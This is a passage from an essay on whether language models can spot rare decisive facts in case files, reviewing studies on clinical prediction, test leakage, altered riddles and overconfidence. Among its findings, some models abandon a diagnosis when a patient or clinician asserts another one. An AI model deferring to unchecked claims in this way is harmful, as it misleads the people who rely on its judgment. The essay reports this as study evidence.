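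How much the notes add seems to depend on how much staff have written by the time of the prediction. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements do not measurably improve 30-day ICU mortality prediction from the first 6 h of the stay* includes a test on 17,763 intensive care stays. Only 20.8% of the stays had nursing notes from the first six hours and 24.5% had physicians' notes, and adding notes never changed the AUC by more than 0.006. *Enhance the after-discharge mortality rate prediction via learning from the medical notes* (2026) reports an AUC about 0.1 higher with notes than without for predicting death after discharge, when the notes are complete.

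A model can have a good AUC and still miss most of the rare cases. *Knowledge-Augmented Large Language Model for Multimodal Electronic Health Record–Based Risk Prediction* describes a group in which about 4% of patients came back within 30 days. General models reading the records caught fewer than 30% of those patients. A classifier trained to predict these returns caught 79%, but only about one in eight of the patients it flagged came back.

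There seems to be no comparison of this kind in child protection, though its case files would suit one. At a Canadian agency described in *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026), caseworkers document their discussions about a family, the services it receives and what they observe.

None of these studies measured how often an AI found a rare decisive fact. The gains almost certainly come from ordinary predictors, since rare facts hardly change an AUC. Many of the models, such as GPT-3.5 and the even older BERT, were also far behind today's best. A newer model would probably miss fewer facts in a long file.

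### Tests that leak the answer

Zhu and colleagues also report a nearly perfect AUC of 0.98 for deaths in hospital. But the models were again given discharge summaries, which staff write at the end of the stay, when they already know whether the patient has died. Zhu and colleagues therefore call the task retrospective classification. In another set of patients, the best model reached an AUC of 0.91 using only notes from the first 24 hours.

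In *Predicting Workers' Compensation Dispute Outcomes with Large Language Models*, Manathunga and Doan (2026) collected 15,406 disputes from North Carolina and asked eight general models whether the injured worker had won. When the models saw only the issues for the hearing, which the worker knows early on, they all did badly, and older text-analysis methods trained on past cases beat them. When they saw the findings of fact, the general models did better than the older methods. But the parties usually establish those findings at the hearing, through expert witnesses and other testimony, and the findings appear in the same document as the decision. The study makes the generous assumption that both sides could know them beforehand. It also compared text methods only with each other, so it can't show whether text predicts outcomes better than fixed fields.

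*Leveraging Large Language Models for Early Detection of Anomaly Work Injury Cases* (2026), a study of unusual work injuries in Hong Kong, comes closer to Ms K's situation. It covers 110,346 cases, of which 85,541 were complete enough to test. General-purpose language models read a short description of each injury and estimated the longest sick leave normally expected. The system flagged a case once the worker's actual sick leave passed that estimate. With the best model, it caught 96% of the unusual cases and correctly left 76% of the ordinary ones unflagged. Based on the published error counts, about 40% of its flags were false.

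The estimates were wrong by 72 days on average and tended to be too long. They gave a rough upper limit for each absence, and a case was detected only when the absence passed that limit. The insurer would be alerted to Ms K only after she had been away too long, and the alert would not mention the plant. The researchers made no comparison with human coordinators.

Developers can keep later information out by showing the model only what staff had written up to the moment of prediction, as *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events* (2026) describes. That isn't enough, because the model's training data may include the outcome. In *Large Language Models*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) prove that a model's average error on a test shows how well it will predict new cases only if the test doesn't overlap with the model's training text. They found that GPT-4o had apparently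 memorised the exact wording of many financial headlines and bills in Congress.

If an AI "predicts" that a prisoner released in 2019 went on to commit a murder, it may be reproducing news coverage from its training data. Removing names helps, but an unusual crime can be recognisable without them. Broken-leg cases are especially prone to this problem because newspapers favour strange events. A test on old cases could therefore make a model look best on the rare cases that matter here.

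Ludwig and colleagues advise researchers to use open models with documented training data or a known cut-off date, and to test them on later outcomes. Manathunga and Doan tried to use only cases more recent than their models but couldn't, mainly because companies update the models so often. Instead they removed names and dates, and checked that two of the models couldn't identify the cases. The risk is lower with confidential records like Hong Kong's, which are unlikely to be in any model's training data.

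A clean test of rare facts would also be slow. If one file in 500 contains a broken-leg fact, an agency needs 10,000 new cases to collect about 20. If the outcome is reoffending within three years, the agency then has to wait that long for the results, by which time the model will be obsolete.

### Facts that nobody wrote down

Even a perfect reader depends on what someone recorded in the file. The closure is on page 31 because Ms K mentioned it and the handler thought it worth typing. Meehl pointed out in 1957 that a fact may be true even if the file doesn't mention it. If a file never mentions alcohol, the person may not drink, or nobody may have asked. A form with a box for alcohol at least prompts somebody to ask, and an empty box shows that nobody did, but free text doesn't show which questions were never asked.

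An AI that reads the case file can catch only the decisive facts that staff write down. If 120 of the invented agency's 200 broken legs in 100,000 cases were in the files, an AI that found all 120 and raised no false alarms would make 120 more correct predictions than the formula. Staff who caught 180 broken legs but raised false alarms in 0.1% of ordinary cases would make about 100 more. So the AI could do slightly better than the staff despite having worse information, but only if it raised fewer than about 25 false alarms in the year. With the staff's false-alarm rate, it would make only about 40 more correct predictions than the formula.

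Facts go missing for many reasons. *Machine Learning Prediction of 90-Day Readmission and Mortality in General Internal Medicine* reports an AUC of only 0.645 for readmission and attributes much of the shortfall to unmeasured factors. Privacy rules exclude some facts, such as the clinical notes that the X-ray system lacked. A caseworker may leave out something a client said in confidence. Notes also take time to write, so an agency that used AI as a reason to employ fewer caseworkers would give the AI thinner files to read.

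A text-reading AI should be more useful when the fact is already in the records and contradicts the formula's inputs, as with the psychiatric patient who denied drinking despite the blood alcohol level in the chart. The AI can check every answer against every page of the chart, which few clinicians have time to do.

### Systems that ask questions

An AI that can ask questions doesn't have to rely on the file. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) describes a study of the company's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, published in *Science* in October 2026. The system and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time and physicians with reference materials were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures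 were 80% and 47%.

The claim that only a person can find out what isn't on the page is now hard to defend. Deciding what to ask next is a large part of diagnosis, and the system was much better at it than the physicians. But a simulated case starts from a written account. Real patients forget things, misunderstand the question and sometimes lie. Medical journals also tend to publish hard cases because they are unusual, so suspecting something rare is a good strategy for solving them, whereas only one case in 500 at the invented agency contains a surprise. The emergency cases partly answer this objection, because the system's lead shrank but remained large. Published cases are also the kind of text that models train on, so results for cases published after the model's cut-off date would be the most convincing.

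Outside hospitals, finding a broken leg usually takes much less skill. The insurer could have an automated service phone every injured worker once a week and ask whether anything had happened that would stop them from going back to work. Ms K would presumably mention the plant closure. Staff could make the same calls, but few agencies could afford to have them phone 100,000 people. The weekly call is like a stop question on the Cornell Index, except that people can answer in their own words. It is unclear how many false exceptions the calls would collect along with the closures, since a worker who had quarrelled with a supervisor would probably mention that too.

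### What someone has to be there to learn

A caseworker on a home visit may smell gas, or notice that a child goes quiet when a stepfather comes in. A nurse may see that a patient who says he is fine can't stand up. A woman whose partner is listening won't tell an automated caller that he hits her, but she may tell a midwife who has found a reason to see her alone. A prisoner may warn an officer about a planned attack on condition that nobody writes it down.

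Cameras and sensors could detect the gas and perhaps the child's silence, if families agreed to have them in the house. They wouldn't help the midwife or the prison officer, whose information comes from people who trust them.

Most of what people notice in this way is less decisive than a broken leg, though. A child's silence is only suggestive, like the parents' worry that influenced doctors in Flanders. Anybody can check a broken-leg fact, so whoever learns it can nearly always put it in a sentence that a machine can read. The exceptions are decisive facts that are too private to write down, or so recent that the person on the spot is the first to know. For example, a housing officer may arrive for a routine visit and find that the tenant died in the night. The agency needs somebody at the door to discover the death and a quick way for them to report it, but the officer doesn't have to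 be good at forecasting.

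## Whether AI gives a rare decisive fact the right weight

Finding a decisive fact in the file helps only if the AI also acts on it. But an AI that acts on too many facts will worsen more predictions than it improves, as the probation officers and most of the bail judges did. Nearly all the evidence on how language models weigh such facts comes from medical questions and puzzles, so it applies only indirectly to Ms K and her closed packing plant.

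### General knowledge in place of outcome data

A language model, like the sociologist and unlike the equation, can use general knowledge to interpret a fact that appears nowhere in the records of outcomes.

Bigan and Dufour (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning*, measured how much such knowledge helps when outcome data are scarce. They gave two language models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, the records and outcomes of 10, 20 or 50 patients and asked for predictions about 400 others. The models had to predict death within 30 days among sepsis patients, the spread of gastric cancer, and the type of acute leukaemia. With only ten patients to learn from, they reached AUCs of 0.78 to 0.94. Conventional methods needed 50 patients to do about as well. The datasets were published after the models' training data ended, so the models couldn't have memorised the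 answers.

The researchers then replaced names like "creatinine" with codes like "C1", rescaled the numbers and changed "survives" and "dies" to 0 and 1. The language models' advantage disappeared, so it must have come from the meaning of the words.

This is good evidence that general knowledge can stand in for missing outcome data, but every fact in the study was an ordinary predictor recorded for every patient. The language models' raw probabilities were also far too extreme, clustering near 0 and 1 until Bigan and Dufour corrected them using known outcomes. A model that extreme might lower patient Jones's chance from .75 to .05 when it should be .54, a larger version of the probation officers' mistake. Bigan and Dufour are shareholders in a company that develops prediction models, and they acknowledge that an agency with data on only 20 patients could hardly set any aside to test such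 a system.

### One detail that reverses the usual answer

A more direct test is to take a familiar problem and add a detail that makes the usual answer wrong. Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 such multiple-choice medical questions, known as mARC, for *Limitations of Large Language Models in Clinical Problem-Solving Arising from Inflexible Reasoning*. In one, a lethargic patient takes warfarin and aspirin, which make bleeding more likely. A doctor would normally worry about bleeding in the brain, but this patient has an invented syndrome and no brain. GPT-4o still recommended plasma and vitamin K to reverse the warfarin, citing the risk of a bleed inside the skull. The right answer was to ask for more of the patient's history.

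Five physicians averaged 66% on these questions. The best models of late 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1, scored 50% and 48%, and several others did no better than guessing. A year later the gap had closed. *Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving* (Shidara, Prem and colleagues, 2026) reported 75% for Claude Opus 4.1 and found no significant difference between the physicians and GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Grok 4 Fast. On the 20 questions most of the physicians got wrong, Claude Opus 4.1 was consistently right on 55% and consistently wrong on 25%.

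The improvement is probably real, though the questions had been public since early 2025 and some of the newer models may have trained on them. A bigger problem here is that every question contains a trap. Someone who always distrusted the obvious answer would do well on mARC and terribly at the invented agency. So the scores give some indication of the catch rate but don't measure false alarms.

*MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 5,383 pairs of cases. Each pair consists of a patient's story and a copy with the key evidence changed so that a different disease is the right diagnosis. A model therefore can't do well on both by always distrusting the obvious diagnosis. GPT-5 diagnosed 54% of the original cases correctly. On the altered copies of those cases, it repeated the old diagnosis 52% of the time and gave the correct new one 29% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated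 the old diagnosis in 61% of such copies and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 43%.

In just over a third of GPT-5's errors, its reasoning left out the changed symptom. In the rest, it mentioned the symptom and still reached the wrong diagnosis, so it failed more often at weighing the fact than at finding it. But Chen and colleagues chose cases in which two diseases were almost equally likely initially, so the changed symptoms are closer to ordinary predictors than to broken legs. There are also no doctors' scores for comparison.

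The same weakness shows up outside medicine. In a well-known riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because Sunday is the horse's name. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed the last word to "Monday", so that the plain reading works. Across 30 such pairs, nine models averaged 84.9% on the real riddles and 50.7% on the altered ones. The 100 people who tried them averaged 50.5% on the real riddles and 80.5% on the altered ones. In over 90% of their errors on the altered riddles, the models offered a clever twist where none was needed. In effect, they overlooked the decisive word and claimed a false exception in the same answer.

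Models were worse at an altered riddle if they could recite the original from memory. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy fell the least, and it was right 91% of the time overall. But Fascendini and colleagues did not use any model's extended reasoning mode, and the mARC results suggest that reasoning helps a good deal with this kind of problem.

In another puzzle, someone must choose whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car must be there. In *The Model Says Walk* (2026), six of seven models together answered only 9 of 108 questions about this and two similar errands correctly. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, got 16 of 18 right. Hiding or contradicting the distance pushed every model towards driving, while changing the purpose of the trip had small and inconsistent effects. The six models behaved like an equation with a large weight on distance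 and no term for the car. Puzzles this short may be less of a problem for later models. The *GPT vs Opus frontier model reasoning benchmark report* (2026), on a personal website, compared GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 with their immediate predecessors on 94 short prompts, including modified riddles. Only a handful of the prompts still separated the models.

### One fact in a long file

The closure of Ms K's plant takes up one line in 40 pages. Researchers often test models on long inputs by inserting a sentence into a long text and asking about it. That is easier than the insurer's task, because the question indicates what to look for. The insurer only asks whether Ms K will be back at work in six weeks, so the model has to identify the remark about the plant as relevant.

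Direct tests of this are scarce, but surrounding text does seem to matter. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the car-wash question, which is only three short sentences, along with a short set of reasoning instructions. The model answered correctly in all 100 trials. When the same instructions were inside a long prompt of the kind companies use in their products, it answered correctly in 0 of 20 trials with one such prompt and 6 of 20 with another.

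The best evidence on what happens when a decisive fact arrives comes from Ling (2026), in *From Hindsight to Foresight*. DeepSeek V3.2 diagnosed patients by requesting one fact at a time, in 181 cases that it could solve when it had the complete record. After three requests it was right in only 33% of them. Ling also had the model rank the facts in each complete case by usefulness, without seeing the diagnosis. When the model had got a case wrong, adding the top-ranked fact corrected the diagnosis 38.8 percentage points more often than adding another fact from the same case. The advantage was 24.8 points for the second-ranked fact and 10.3 for the third.

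So a wrong diagnosis often changes when the decisive fact turns up, and Ling found no clear sign that it matters whether the fact comes early or late, though that comparison included only 33 cases. The larger problem was that in 65% of the cases, the model didn't obtain the top-ranked fact within six requests. Microsoft's diagnostic system seems much better at obtaining such facts, so this needn't be a lasting weakness.

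A less noticed result in the same study bears on false exceptions. Over the first three steps, the facts the model requested shifted its probabilities almost as much as the top-ranked facts did. But they raised the probability of the correct diagnosis by only 8 points, compared with 30 points for the top-ranked facts. The model gave the facts it requested more weight than they deserved.

### Details that should not matter

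The opposite error is to let an irrelevant detail change the answer. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered patients' messages without changing the medical content and compared the treatment advice that language models gave. The changes included typos, extra white space, missing gender markers and uncertain, dramatic or informal language (Zewe, *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments*). All four models, including GPT-4, became 7% to 9% more likely to advise patients to care for themselves at home (Medical Economics, *Even a small typo can throw off AI medical advice*). Colourful or uncertain language had the largest effect.

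Tone is sometimes relevant, and the Flemish doctors were right to take some notice when a parent was worried. But the models in this study responded to tone in the wrong way, by being more likely to tell patients who sounded frightened or unsure to stay at home. These models are old, and newer ones may be less sensitive to typos.

Some details mislead because they look decisive. *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (2026) gave models information about a patient in stages and found that laboratory results prompted them to answer early, whether or not the rest of the information was sufficient. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered sooner when the same results came near the start.

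Overconfidence makes this worse, because it leads a model to override a formula when it should only adjust it. In a study published in *JAMA Network Open* in April 2026, Marc Succi of Harvard Medical School and colleagues tested 21 models on 29 clinical vignettes. The models usually got the final diagnosis right but were poor at keeping other possibilities open, according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026). Newer reasoning models had improved only a little, according to an epocrates summary. Maximin Lange of King's College London separately noticed that a model would give the same numerical confidence for a patient unlike any in its training data as for a textbook case.

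Lange and colleagues built a framework called BODHI that encourages a model to hedge and ask for more information. It raised the share of cases in which one model asked an appropriate clarifying question from under 8% to 97%, and raised another model's share from zero to about 74%. Asking is a mild response, like a stop question on the Cornell Index, so it may be a sensible way to use an AI's suspicions. But Lange's team has tested the framework only on vignettes, and a fair test would also count unnecessary questions.

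### Claims that may be untrue

Meehl required that anyone could check a broken-leg fact. A case file mixes checked facts with things that someone only said, and language models seem to give too much weight to what people say. In *The Patient Is Always Right* (2026), researchers gave models a patient's belief about the diagnosis, in four graded versions. Every model abandoned its leading diagnosis in some cases at every level, on both exam-style questions and harder cases. Doctors' opinions have a similar effect. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) tested whether a model changed its final diagnosis after a clinician argued for a different one, and found that the clinician's input could lead to either accurate or harmful recommendations.

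Some deference is reasonable, since patients and doctors know things that the file leaves out. But an unchecked report can be a poor reason for an override, even if such reports are usually made in good faith. Suppose that, of 100,000 injured workers, 200 have lost their jobs because a plant closed, and all 200 tell the insurer. Another 0.5% of the remaining workers, or 499 people, report a closure that turns out to be a rumour or a two-week shutdown. Only 29% of the reports are true. If the formula is 90% accurate on ordinary cases, an AI that overrode it after every report would gain 200 correct predictions and lose about 399. If the AI first phoned the plant, or asked a clerk to, it would keep the 200 and lose almost none.

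People may also learn which sentence changes the decision. A claimant who wants a longer absence approved could mention a closure, just as officers in Virginia found ways to slant the answers that went into a bail score.

### How many false alarms an AI can afford

The same break-even rule for overrides applies to AI and staff. Suppose an AI catches 75% of the invented agency's 200 broken legs, the same percentage Claude Opus 4.1 scored on mARC. Its 150 catches would offset at most 187 false alarms, or about one in every 530 ordinary cases. None of the tests described here could show whether a model meets that standard.

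A text-reading AI is useful partly because it can read long files, but every extra page also adds facts that could mislead it. If each file contains 50 facts that might look important, the AI must mistake fewer than one in about 27,000 of them for a broken leg.

False alarms are fairly easy to measure because an agency has thousands of ordinary files. If an AI got through 1,600 of them without a false alarm, the agency could be about 95% confident that the true rate was below one in 530. The catch rate is harder to measure because real broken legs are rare. Among 10,000 new cases there would be about 20, and an AI that caught 18 of them could have a true catch rate anywhere from 68% to 99%.

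To get around this, the insurer could copy 1,000 old files, insert a line about a factory closing for good, and count how often the AI changes its prediction. It wouldn't have to wait for outcomes, because a permanent closure determines the outcome. If the AI caught 900 of the 1,000, its true catch rate for that kind of fact would be between about 88% and 92%. The insurer could also insert near misses, such as a factory that shuts for a week in August, and count how often the AI wrongly makes an exception. Chen and colleagues' altered cases and Ling's added facts are versions of this method.

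Planting facts, though, tests the AI only on exceptions somebody has thought of, and a formula's maker could turn most of those into stop questions without any AI. The AI is most valuable for exceptions nobody anticipated, and its record on those has to build up slowly from real cases.

### The same mistake in every case

Suppose an agency sees 200 broken legs a year, and its hundred caseworkers each miss one in ten at random. They miss 20 in all, scattered over every kind of exception. An AI that also misses 20 has the same catch rate, but its 20 could be every case in which the decisive fact is a death abroad. Then nobody whose relative has died abroad gets the right decision, and the agency may not notice, since it has no correct decisions of that kind to compare with. Caseworkers share blind spots too, as the bail judges' reactions to shocking crimes suggest, but they are less alike than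 copies of one program.

The *MedEinst* results also show that different models can share blind spots. Nearly all of them did badly on altered cases involving certain diseases, such as pulmonary embolism and early HIV infection, whose symptoms resemble those of more common conditions like flu or anxiety. Using a second model as a check would therefore help less than one might hope. Having copies of one model work together didn't help either. Two systems that did this with Qwen3-32B got both cases in a pair right 10.3% and 8.1% of the time, compared with 11.9% for the model working alone. Chen and colleagues built a system that checks the evidence for and against each diagnosis and draws on corrected practice cases. It did better, but still got only 24.2% of pairs right.

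One advantage of a repeated mistake is that it can be fixed everywhere at once. After the insurer discovers that its AI overlooks closures, it can change the instructions, rerun the AI on last year's files and see the result the same day. Retraining a hundred caseworkers takes much longer, and there is little evidence that training reduces false alarms.

### A replacement or a second claimant

There is a strong case that AI removes the person's special role in catching exceptions. People had that role because formulas could not use a fact missing from their data, but language models can. On questions designed to trap them, the best models of 2025 did as well as physicians, and stronger models have since replaced them. Nobody has measured how often officials catch real exceptions, and most studies suggest that they claim exceptions far too often. If a person and an AI read the same file, there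 is currently no good reason to expect the person to be better at spotting the decisive fact in it.

The opposite conclusion is that AI only adds another fallible source of exceptions. The models have familiar faults. They stick to the usual answer when a detail has changed, react to facts that don't matter and defer to whoever speaks confidently. Asking a person to approve the AI's exceptions may not help much because, as Lange points out, it is hard to disagree with a fluent, sensible-sounding recommendation on a busy shift.

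How the agency combines the two makes a large difference. Suppose staff catch 90% of broken legs and the AI catches the 60% that are in the files, and each raises false alarms in 0.1% of ordinary cases. If their mistakes are independent, the results over 100,000 cases are:

| Who may override the formula | Broken legs caught | False alarms | Correct predictions, compared with the formula alone |
|---|---|---|---|
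| Staff only | 180 | 100 | 100 more |
| AI only | 120 | 100 | 40 more |
| Either one | 192 | 200 | 32 more |
| Both, only when they agree | 108 | Almost none | 108 more |

Letting either the AI or the staff override the formula would eliminate about two thirds of the gain the staff make by themselves. Requiring both to agree would do slightly better than relying on the staff alone, but only if the AI and the staff raise false alarms in different cases. If half of the AI's false alarms were in the same cases as the staff's, the agreement rule would gain only about 68 correct predictions. If missing a broken leg were ten times as bad as an ordinary mistake, letting either one override would be the best of the four rules, slightly better than relying on the staff.
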